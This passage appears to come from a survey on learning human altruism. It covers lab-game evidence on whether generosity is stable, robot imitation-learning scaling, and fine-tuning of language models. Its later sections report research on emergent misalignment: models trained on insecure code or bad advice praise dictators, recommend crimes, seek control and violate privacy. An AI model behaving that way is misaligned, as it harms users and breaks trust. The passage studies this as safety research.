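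Even then, the weight would depend on the units. Their example has two routes, which score −1.8 and −2.1 for efficiency and −2.0 and −1.2 for sustainability. A driver who counts efficiency twice as much as sustainability gets totals of −5.6 and −5.4, and takes the second route. If fuel is measured in units twice as large, the sustainability scores become −1.0 and −0.6, the totals become −4.6 and −4.8, and the same driver takes the first route. A weight of 0.27 learned from onions likewise doesn't determine how much an agent will give away until a designer decides how much money an onion stands for.

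## Do people have a stable level of altruism to learn?

Oliveira and colleagues took the level of generosity that people had shown with onions and had a program apply it to money. This makes sense only if those people would be about as generous with money. In the surly-kitchen experiment, the designers choose the assistant's λ, so the chefs' own levels of altruism only have to stay constant during the recordings.

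Most of the evidence on whether people have a stable level of altruism comes from short games played for real money. In the dictator game, one person decides how to divide a sum with a stranger who has no say. In a public goods game, each member of a group chooses how much to pay into a pot, which the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if neither does. In a trust game, one player can give money to another, who then returns some of it or keeps it all.

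### Consistent choices within one setting

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) had 176 economics students divide tokens with an anonymous partner under eight or eleven sets of terms, which varied how much a token was worth to each person. When 60 tokens were worth two points each to the student and one to the partner, students passed on an average of 12.7. When the values were reversed, they passed on 19.4.

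The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) tests whether any ordinary utility function could explain all of a person's choices. A student fails it by, for example, choosing division A when B was available, then choosing B when A was available and would have left tokens unspent. Only 18 students broke this rule or a related one, and the violations were negligible for all but three of them. The students didn't pass by luck, because people choosing at random would have broken the rules 78% of the time with eight decisions and 95% of the time with eleven.

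Their preferences were consistent but differed a great deal from person to person. About 23% always kept everything. Another 14% always equalised the payoffs, and 6% always gave the tokens to whoever would get more points from them, as someone with λ = 1 would. No value of λ on money describes the equalisers, because they care about the difference between the two payoffs.

The experiment varied only the prices and the number of tokens, and the students made all their choices in one sitting. Andreoni and Miller expected preferences to shift with the degree of anonymity, the partner's sex and the wording of the decision. Their students gave away 23% on average when tokens were worth the same to giver and recipient. In two earlier experiments with stricter anonymity measures, the averages were 9% and 15%.

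### The same people three months later

*The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) tested whether people's altruism is stable over time. In February and again in May 2010, students in Zurich faced the same 117 choices between two ways of splitting money with a stranger. In two thirds of the choices, the stranger had supposedly just made a kind or an unkind move. Of the 200 students who began, 174 came back, and the analysis covers the 160 whose choices were consistent enough to model.

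Their model builds on Charness and Rabin's, with separate weights for being ahead and behind, and adjusts them for kind as well as unkind treatment. A statistical procedure then sorted the students into types that were not defined in advance, and three types fitted best. The table converts each type's weights into λ, which for two people is the number of dollars a person would pay to raise the other's payoff by one dollar.

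| Type | Share of students | λ when ahead | λ when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 35–40% | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | close to 0 | −0.78 |

A single model fitted to everyone gives a λ of about 0.33 when a player is ahead and 0.1 when behind, which matches none of the three types. The reward functions that Oliveira and colleagues learned from whole groups are also averages across players.

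In May, 76% of the students were the same type as in February. If students had been assigned to types at random, with the same shares each time, about 42% would have matched. The two altruistic types were more stable. Only 57% of the students classed as averse to being behind in May had been in that class in February.

The students also played ten trust games, which tested whether the types carry over to a new task. Returning the partner's trust raised the partner's payoff from 0 to 900 points and lowered the student's own payoff by anywhere from 0 to 900. Personality, cognitive skills and demographic data explained 5.9% of the variation in who returned trust. Adding the predictions from the three types raised this to 34.9%. Some of the improvement probably has little to do with stable differences between people, because the predictions also depend on how many points the student would give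 up, and everyone returns trust less often when they would give up more.

The predictions also underestimated how much students would give. With λ at 0.15, a moderate altruist should pay at most 135 points to give a partner 900, yet these students often paid more. Students averse to being behind should never have returned anything, but they returned about as much as the moderate altruists. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that a trusting move makes the partner's good intentions unusually obvious. If so, even carefully estimated weights missed something that affected how students behaved in the new game.

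### Weak links between games

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand proposed in 2014 that people have a "cooperative phenotype", a general tendency to give up something to benefit others. Among their American online participants, those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in another. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, repeated the analysis with more than 7,000 people in four countries. The table shows how strongly giving in the dictator game correlated with contributions in the public goods game.

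| Country | People who played both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 605 | 0.22 |
| Sweden | 199 | 0.12 |
| Austria | 320 | 0.13 |
| United States | 582 | 0.31 |

All four correlations are positive, though the Swedish and Austrian ones could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. In Norway, giving in the dictator game was almost unrelated to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, with a correlation of 0.05 among 915 people.

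A correlation of 0.22 means that what people give in one game accounts for about 5% of the variation in what they give in the other. This understates how much the underlying tendencies have in common, because a single decision is a noisy measure of a person's attitude. If people who played either game twice showed a correlation of only 0.5 between their two attempts, the observed 0.22 would imply a correlation of 0.44 between the tendencies. Even then, one tendency would leave most of the variation in the other unexplained.

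More recent work also points to a common element. In *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, the same people faced ten situations involving generosity, trust, fairness, division of labour, punishment and other aspects of cooperation. They tended to behave consistently, and the aspects correlated with one another.

Reigstad and colleagues also followed the Norwegians for about four months. People who had given nothing in either game at the start later cooperated at an average rate of about 30%, while those who had given everything in both later cooperated at about 60%. The gap between the two groups shrank from 100 percentage points to about 30. A learner that took the first round of choices at face value would have ranked the groups correctly but greatly overestimated how much they differed.

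The study also reports that 71% of individual responses in Norway and the United States were highly stable, meaning that a person's average cooperation changed by less than a third of the full scale. This is weaker evidence of a stable personal level of altruism than it sounds, because comparing two strangers who each gave half would also show perfect stability.

### Giving when taking is allowed

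All the dictator games so far assumed a particular menu of choices, which List (2007) changed in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*. He gave students at the University of Maryland 5 dollars each and gave the dictators another 5, which they could share in steps of 50 cents. Some dictators could also take money from their partner. In the last version, everyone first earned the money by sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

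| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5, or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

If people have a fixed λ and diminishing returns to money, someone whose best choice is to give a dollar should still give it when taking becomes possible. The averages in the table imply that nine or ten of the 46 dictators in the second version, about a fifth, took the dollar. Even if all of them would otherwise have given, they account for only about 20 of the 36 percentage points by which giving fell. The rest would have to come from people who gave nothing but would have given if taking were impossible, even though both versions allowed giving nothing. In samples this small, that remainder could be chance, but the overall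 fall in giving is statistically significant. An earlier experiment by Bardsley, in which dictators could take up to two units, found a similar shift.

Whether people had earned the money also mattered. The last two versions offered the same possible final payoffs, so a person with a fixed λ would choose the same in both. At least half the dictators took some of the money when it was a windfall, but only 28% did when both sides had worked for it. In that version, 66% neither gave nor took.

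List suggests that people infer which social norm applies from the options they are given. Keeping everything looks completely selfish when people can only give, but it can look restrained when they can also take. He acknowledges that his experiment cannot identify the mechanism. Each dictator also played only one version of the game, so he did not observe anyone changing their behavior between versions.

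### Two choices that no single λ explains

Imagine one person who does switch. She has 10 units of money and her partner has 5. When she can only give, she gives 2. When she can also take up to 4 of her partner's units, she gives and takes nothing. Suppose the intrinsic reward from money is its natural logarithm, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If she transfers g units, her effective reward is

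ln(10 − g) + λ ln(5 + g).

(Without diminishing returns, she would give either nothing or everything she could, unless λ were exactly 1.)

With transfers in whole units, it is enough to compare each choice with its neighbours.

| Choice | Better than | Condition on λ |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 2, taking impossible | giving 1 | at least ln(9/8)/ln(7/6) ≈ 0.76 |
| Gives 2, taking impossible | giving 3 | at most 1 |
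| Gives 0, taking possible | giving 1 | at most ln(10/9)/ln(6/5) ≈ 0.58 |
| Gives 0, taking possible | taking 1 | at least ln(11/10)/ln(5/4) ≈ 0.43 |

Her gift requires a λ between 0.76 and 1, but her restraint requires one between 0.43 and 0.58. A different curve for the value of money would not reconcile these ranges. She could give 2 or 0 in both games, so if she prefers the outcome of giving 2 in one, she should prefer it in the other. No utility function that depends only on the two final amounts can explain both choices, unless she is indifferent between the two outcomes.

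Under the softmax model, she could have a fixed λ and still have given 2 on one occasion and 0 on another by chance. A learner would have to see the pattern repeat before rejecting a fixed λ.

She may also have a stable λ alongside another motive. Suppose her λ is 0.5, and she feels uncomfortable giving less than 2 when she can give but not take. At λ = 0.5, the effective reward of giving 2 is about 0.055 lower than that of keeping everything. Any discomfort larger than this explains why she gives 2, and the discomfort disappears once she can also take. An observer who sees only the giving game and leaves discomfort out of the model will infer a λ of at least 0.76. That estimate will predict her later gifts in the giving game very well, but it will be wrong in other settings.

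Andreoni and Miller's findings may fit with List's because a person can be consistent within one kind of choice and still act differently outside it. In Andreoni and Miller's main test, the students always chose how much to give, at varying prices, so any pressure created by that kind of choice was present every time.

### Preferring not to know

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber used a dictator game with two options. People behaved significantly less generously in versions that let them leave the link between their choice and its results uncertain, either to themselves or to the person affected.

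An example shows why a fixed λ can't explain this. A dictator can take 6 dollars or 5. Taking 6 leaves the partner with either 1 dollar or 5, each equally likely, and taking 5 leaves the partner with the other amount. The dictator can find out for free which choice leaves the partner with more. The amounts are small enough that we can treat each additional dollar as worth the same.

If he knows that taking 6 leaves his partner with 1, he takes 5 instead when 5 + 5λ is more than 6 + λ, which is when λ is above 0.25. If he doesn't know, his partner can expect 3 whichever he takes, so he takes 6 and his expected effective reward is 6 + 3λ. If his λ is above 0.25 and he finds out before choosing, he can expect 5.5 + 5λ, which is more than 6 + 3λ for exactly those values of λ. Anyone who would choose the fair split when informed should therefore want to be informed, and the option of staying ignorant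 should make no difference to how fair people are.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the study with a double-blind procedure and controls for other explanations, and confirmed the result. Some of what looks like concern for a partner therefore seems to be reluctance to harm them knowingly. Someone with that motive may be considerate when the consequences are obvious, as in a small shared kitchen, but much less considerate when they have to choose to find out how their actions affect others.

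### Outside the laboratory

*On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* compares participants' behaviour in several games with their behaviour in situations arranged in the field and with their own reports of past behaviour. The games did a "poor job" of explaining either kind of behaviour outside the laboratory. Applying a reward learned from a task with onions to decisions about donations assumes a similar link between behaviour in one setting and behaviour in another.

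The evidence is mixed, however. Bruhin and colleagues cite several studies in which trust, charitable giving or contributions to public goods did correlate between the laboratory and the field. A single act in the field is also at least as noisy a measure of altruism as a single move in a game, and that noise weakens any correlation between them.

Even the description of a game can affect how people play it. In Cronk's study of trust games, Maasai men played differently when the game was linked to a gift-giving tradition, though the payoffs were the same. A learner that records only payoffs and moves would infer two groups with different attitudes, when there may be one group following two sets of customs.

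### What a learner would have to observe

To learn how a person's concern for others depends on the setting, a learner needs recordings of her in different settings. To learn the effect of the available choices, it needs at least one task in which she can only help or not help, and one in which she can also take or obstruct. In the onion game, players could only share or not share, and the bot kept asking for help, so the recordings can't show whether players shared out of concern for the other chef or reluctance to refuse a request.

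The audience also has to vary, so that the partner or the experimenter can see some choices and neither can see others. The state should include what the person knew when she acted. Otherwise, a learner may mistake a choice made in ignorance for indifference, or miss that she could have found out and didn't. To detect framing effects, the learner needs the task description as an input and recordings in which the description changes but the payoffs stay the same.

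A learner could measure the effect of the partner's conduct using a design from Bruhin and colleagues. They presented the same choice with and without an earlier kind or unkind move by the partner, so any difference in the answers had to come from that move. After a kind move, the strong altruists' λ when ahead rose from 0.86 to 1.59.

Varying all of these features takes a lot of data. If audience, choice set, framing and partner can each take two values, there are 16 kinds of situation. If each feature adds a fixed amount to λ, five well-chosen kinds are enough in principle. But if the features interact, the learner may need all 16, with enough choices in each to average out the noise.

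Pooling data from many demonstrators would help, since a learner could use it to estimate the effects of context and would need the individual's demonstrations only to estimate their starting level of altruism. In the trust games, predictions based on three types of student explained 34.9% of the variation, and adding each student's own estimates raised this only to 37.4%. But context affected the types differently. Kindness made the strong altruists more generous and had practically no effect on the moderate ones, so a learner that assumed the same effect for everyone would get both wrong.

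## What do large models do after training on narrow examples?

The small IRL programs described so far used only their recordings, the dynamics and their designers' assumptions. Today's large robot and language models also learn mostly by imitation, but developers first train them broadly on text, images or the movements of many robots. Developers then fine-tune them, which means continuing the training on a smaller set of examples. How a model acts outside those examples depends on both stages.

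### More places or more repetitions

Robot experiments give the clearest measure of how much variety in the demonstrations matters. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers used behaviour cloning to teach a robot single tasks, such as pouring water into a mug or setting a computer mouse on its pad. People recorded the demonstrations with hand-held grippers in up to 32 places, and the researchers tested the robot in eight new ones.

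One comparison used 16 places with four objects in each and raised the number of demonstrations from 64 to 6,400. Performance levelled off at about 800 demonstrations. Adding places kept improving performance, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. With 32 places, a different object in each and 50 demonstrations per place, the robot succeeded 85% of the time at pouring and 92.5% at placing a computer mouse, using objects it had never handled. The same method succeeded 87.5% of the time at folding towels and 90% at unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for those two tasks in an afternoon.

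The remaining errors shrink slowly as the number of places grows. For the mouse task, the robot scored 0.93 out of 1 with 32 places. The researchers' fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, but they did not test this. These figures imply that the error roughly halves each time the number of places quadruples.

The pouring robot needed both a general ability to see and demonstrations that adapted that ability to the task. The part of its network that processes camera images had already trained on a large collection of pictures, and after fine-tuning on the demonstrations, the policy scored 0.90. A network of the same size trained from scratch on the same demonstrations scored 0.03, and one whose pre-trained part stayed frozen during fine-tuning scored zero.

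### Unseen homes and undemonstrated tasks

Each of those policies performs only one task. A vision-language-action model instead takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *π0.5* (2025) describes such a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model's training data included about 400 hours of housework by mobile robots in about 100 homes, recordings of other kinds of robots, and captioned images from the web.

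The developers tested the model in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robot put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and loose items in a drawer, and the developers report consistent success over ten trials per task. Their score gives credit for partial progress, so moving half the dishes earns about 50%.

They also trained versions on 3 to 104 locations while holding the amount of data constant. In mock homes built for testing, the version with 104 locations did about as well as one that had trained in the test homes themselves. Without data from the other robots and the web, performance was significantly worse, even for a version that had trained in the test homes. Removing only the web data made no significant difference on whole household tasks, but it hurt performance on kinds of object that no robot had handled in training.

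Results also vary widely between models. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) compares models on four real tasks, including unzipping a bag and folding shorts. π0, a predecessor of π0.5, succeeded about 72% of the time under familiar conditions and 58% with unseen objects. ACT, an imitation method without π0's broad robot training, fell from 48% to 5%. But two other broadly trained models, OpenVLA and RDT-1B, succeeded only about 13% of the time even under familiar conditions, so broad training doesn't guarantee good performance.

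Doing a task that wasn't demonstrated is harder for these models than working in a home they haven't seen. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), π0.5 averaged a 24% success rate on tasks missing from its fine-tuning data. It did no better on some tasks it had trained on. For example, it never fitted a shape into a sorter, though it always took the meat off the grill.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) claims that the company's latest model can operate unfamiliar kitchen appliances and fold laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry recordings. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can figure out tasks*, the model succeeded only 5% of the time in an early test with an air fryer, but 95% of the time after a researcher spent half an hour improving the instructions. It also needs someone to guide it step by step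 through a long task such as making toast. The instructions therefore supply some of what the demonstrations lack, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what instructions the model received.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements. The model averaged 57.4% on RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, 10.8 percentage points above the previous best. Its largest gain came on combinations of tasks that were absent from training.

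A robot can do all of this without caring about the people in the house. Most of the evidence about attitudes comes from language models.

### Insecure code and praise for dictators

Fine-tuning a language model on example answers is a form of behaviour cloning. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next word or part of a word. Training also changes the model's answers in states outside the examples, and in 2025 Betley and colleagues found that these changes can be far-reaching.

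Researchers fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which the assistant's code contained security holes. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had registered in advance. The second figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour is. An answer counts as misaligned if a language model acting as judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

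Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original effects were strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Later work produced them by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect appears across model families and sizes, even when training adjusts only one very small add-on to the network.

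### The same code for a different reason

A second dataset from Betley and colleagues contained nearly the same vulnerable code, but this time the user requested it for a security course.

| | Insecure-code data | Educational data |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | Ordinary programming help | Vulnerable code for teaching |
| What the assistant writes | Code with a security hole | Nearly identical code |
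| Apparent motive | Carelessness or ill will | Helpfulness |
| Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 20% on the eight questions | Largely absent |

The code alone therefore can't explain the spread. One explanation is that training works like inferring who would write such an answer. Suppose a conscientious programmer would leave a security hole in ordinary work 5% of the time, and a hostile one 50% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds that the author is hostile by ten, and three examples multiply them by a thousand. If both programmers would supply vulnerable code 95% of the time when a teacher asks for it, those examples don't change the odds.

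Training doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but the calculation shows how identical actions can support different conclusions, just as an onion that stays on the counter can point to spite, selfishness or a false belief. It also shows why the conclusion would affect other topics. A hostile programmer probably gives hostile advice about medicine too, whereas not knowing much about security is little evidence of someone's views on dictators.

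Nadaf tried to reproduce the contrast with Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, and got a mixed result. He measured how much the first training step raised the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code raised it more than the educational version did in 69% of 75 groups of questions, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. A first step on harmless chat raised it more than insecure code did.

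After 375 steps, models trained on the educational version did not give fewer misaligned answers than those trained on insecure code. The rates were 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version and 1.8% to 5.2% for insecure code. The rates are low, and the result comes from one researcher testing one model. Still, the educational control is the best evidence that motive matters, and its effect did not hold in this test.

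### A trait the model already represents

The inference explanation requires the model to have some idea of a hostile author before fine-tuning. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the "persona selection model", in which a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and later training brings out and refines one of them. On this view, a few thousand examples can have wide effects because they only need to shift the model towards a character it can already simulate.

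Nadaf looked for such a character inside the model before any narrow training. He had the model read the same response twice, with the speaker introduced once as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's internal activity reflected how the speaker had been described. Across four unrelated domains, including code and sports, these differences lay largely in the same few directions. The overlap was 657 times what random directions would give, and about 82% of the shared part was separate from differences in writing style.

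He then blocked these directions while fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

These results support a general trait less strongly than they seem to. Blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn the bad advice and stay well behaved elsewhere. And Nadaf found the directions by describing a speaker as reckless, so it is not very surprising that adding them makes the model reckless.

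His experiment with mixed data is harder to dismiss. He kept the total number of harmful examples fixed but spread them over four domains instead of one, and broad misalignment increased by more than his controls for mixing could explain. If training merely taught separate bad habits, they should have been weaker, because there were fewer examples of each. The result fits better with the idea that training provides evidence about a character, since misconduct in four fields is stronger evidence than misconduct in one. Varied demonstrations helped the robots in much the same way.

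In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn a harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned, but they had to add a KL-divergence penalty to get this narrow solution. The general solution, in which the model becomes broadly misaligned, fits the training data better, withstands disturbances better, and has more influence on how the model predicts ordinary pre-training text.

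This resembles choosing a reward function from the feasible set in IRL. The harmful examples fit both a narrow and a general explanation, and the training method determines which one the model adopts. Unlike in IRL, a large model's preference for one explanation comes from prior training, and no designer chose it explicitly.

### Other explanations for the spread

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that explanations based on personas obscure a simpler pattern. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations, and asked each resulting model 822 questions taken from real conversations. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the original model's internal representation of each question was from the average of the training prompts. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned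 model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with close to zero in the original models.

The correlation is probably somewhat inflated. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported the network layer that gave the best result. They also chose questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. But the pattern is hard to dismiss because it appeared across many layers and in all 12 settings.

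They then changed the format of datasets while keeping the content. For instance, they turned a patient's question and the bad answer into a programming exercise that contained the same bad advice. Data formatted as advice produced significantly more misalignment than data formatted as code, and changing the format reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. A hostile author is just as hostile in either format, so the inference explanation alone doesn't predict such a large drop.

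Li and colleagues also dispute that all these models share one misaligned trait. In one model, training on medical advice and training on financial advice changed the internal activity in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

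Behaviour also differs with the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice made directly harmful recommendations. Perhaps there are several bad characters, or perhaps "character" is too simple a description of what changes. Nadaf found that code shared the reckless directions with his other domains. However, he extracted those directions from the model before fine-tuning, using descriptions of a speaker, while Li and colleagues compared models after fine-tuning, so they may have measured different things.

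Distance predicts which questions the training will affect, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code leads to praise for dictators instead of, say, badly formatted answers. The persona account offers a reason for the content of the answers, though it explains little about why only some questions bring out the harmful character.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a third account, in which the model already had a harmful trait and narrow fine-tuning wears away the safety training that was holding it back. The original controls are a problem for this account, because fine-tuning on secure code or on the educational version also changed the models but didn't produce the same behaviour.

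### Cooperation learned in one game

If narrow examples can make a model more harmful in general, they might also make it kinder. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used rewards instead of demonstrations to train Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model, to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that copied the model's previous move. One version lost 3 points whenever it defected against an opponent who had just cooperated. The researchers call this a deontological reward because it enforces a rule. Another version received a utilitarian reward, the sum of both players' points.

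After 1,000 rounds of training updates, the models played four other games as a test, with new names for the actions. The deontological model kept to its rule almost perfectly in all of them. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly all the time, whatever the payoffs. This was a mistake in Iterated Defective Coordination, where the players earn the highest joint total by defecting.

The payoffs in the training game help explain this failure. They give the following joint totals:

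| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 6 | 4 |
| Model defects | 4 | 2 |

Cooperating always adds 2 to the total, so a model that wants the largest total and one that simply likes cooperating earn the same reward, and training on this game alone can't distinguish them. A second game in which defection sometimes raised the total would have distinguished them, much as a second set of dynamics can rule out a wrong reward in IRL.

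Some of the transfer may also come from the action names used in training. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two names, the model's behaviour changed, because it had tied each name to its old meaning. The models also tended to follow their trained pattern in unrelated prompts that used the same names but had no payoffs. The main test used new names, so the models could not have relied on the trained ones, but all five games still presented the same kind of table in the same format. *MoralReason* (2025) similarly argues that the training and test games are too alike to prove that the moral principle generalised.

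*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) comes closer to learning from demonstrations. It fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of choices calculated from a selfish or a moral utility function, then tested both versions in three kinds of game. The two versions behaved differently from each other, but neither always acted consistently with its stated expectations of the other player. The selfish version also proposed equal splits in the ultimatum game. That can be a selfish choice if the proposer expects the other player to reject low offers, so an observer couldn't identify its motive from the offers alone.

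### From a team vote to a struggle for food

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, tested a larger change of task. They used a team version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which five agents discuss each round and then vote on whether their team will cooperate. A large model, Kimi-K2, played 10,000 simulated games. They kept the examples in which Kimi-K2 cooperated on principle and removed those in which it reasoned about retaliation. They then trained the smaller Qwen3-14B to imitate the remaining examples.

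In scenarios that were not in the training data, a team of five unmodified Qwen models cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of them with the trained model raised this to 62.2%. When the trained model could announce its vote but not argue for it, the rate was only 38%, so most of its influence came from persuading its teammates.

Hsing and colleagues then put the trained model into Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. Each agent uses up one much faster than the other, so it has to trade. All the agents were told to exploit others. The trained agents still completed 91.5% of their trades, compared with 21.6% for unmodified agents, and 85% of the trained agents avoided starvation, compared with 13% of the unmodified ones.

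This is a large effect in a very different setting. But trading in Sugarscape benefits both sides, so the result is better evidence of cooperation than of altruism. Honouring a deal takes some restraint, because an agent can profit by breaking it, but an agent that keeps its promises mainly to stay alive would behave in much the same way. Hsing and colleagues also compared the trained population only with an unmodified one. A third group, trained on equally long discussions without the cooperative content, would have shown how much of the gain came from better negotiating.

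Experience within a conversation seems to carry over less well than training. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), language models played ten rounds of a game in groups, some of which included agents that always cooperated. The models then played a new one-shot game, in which those who had been grouped with these agents were not significantly more generous than the others. The type of model predicted generosity better than experience did. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, but only when its earlier choices had been public and the always-cooperating agents had made up a fifth of its group.

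### Does good behaviour spread as widely as bad?

Del Pinal and colleagues looked for the reverse of emergent misalignment. They started with a version of Mistral-7B that would help with almost anything and gave harmful answers more than 90% of the time on a safety test. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe responses to requests for help with harassment. For other versions, they used safe responses to requests for help with illegal acts instead. A larger model wrote the safe responses following one of four short constitutions, three based on ethical theories and one on an instruction to serve human beings.

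Every version became much safer across the whole test, which also covered topics such as weapons and cybercrime. In the least successful version, the rate of harmful answers fell by about 56 percentage points. The improvement extended to categories that the researchers had removed from the training data, although models trained on a broad mix of requests were safer still.

The models also partly picked up the ethical theory behind their training data. Those trained on consequentialist responses agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about following moral rules, even though their training examples were only about refusing harmful requests. The model trained to be subordinate matched the theory behind its data less closely. The safe responses may have used the vocabulary of their constitution, in which case the models may have learned the vocabulary rather than the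 theory.

Similar evidence comes from a student project at Harvard, *some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, where training on well-behaved answers about bioethics improved answers about environmental policy. The results are preliminary, and in one example the judge's score rose only from 75 to 85 out of 100.

The drop of 56 points is not directly comparable with the 20% of misaligned answers after training on insecure code. Del Pinal and colleagues began with a model that was nearly always unsafe and so had much room to improve, while Betley and colleagues began with models that rarely misbehaved. Refusing is also unusually easy to generalise, because a harmful request about weapons looks a lot like one about harassment. A fair comparison would start from the same model, with equal room to improve or worsen, and use matched examples of good and bad conduct.

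*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model playing a dictator game gave away 46.4% of its money by default. An instruction to act as a generous person raised this only to 49.1%, while an instruction to act as a selfish one lowered it to 22.1%. A model that already gives away nearly half can't show much improvement on this measure, even if its prosocial training succeeds.

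Good prior training doesn't seem to protect a model from later harmful examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the text about AI in models' pre-training data. A model trained on more text about well-behaved AI was less misaligned to begin with. But after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four models in the study became broadly misaligned.

Models may not have a single cooperative trait that training could strengthen. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that makes it cooperate more in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, where two players can hunt a stag together or each catch a hare alone, strengthening the same direction made the model choose the hare, the safer option, more often. Adjusting the direction gave no fine control over the model's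 choices in a game where two players want to meet but prefer different events, and no control at all in a guessing game where the players' interests are opposed.
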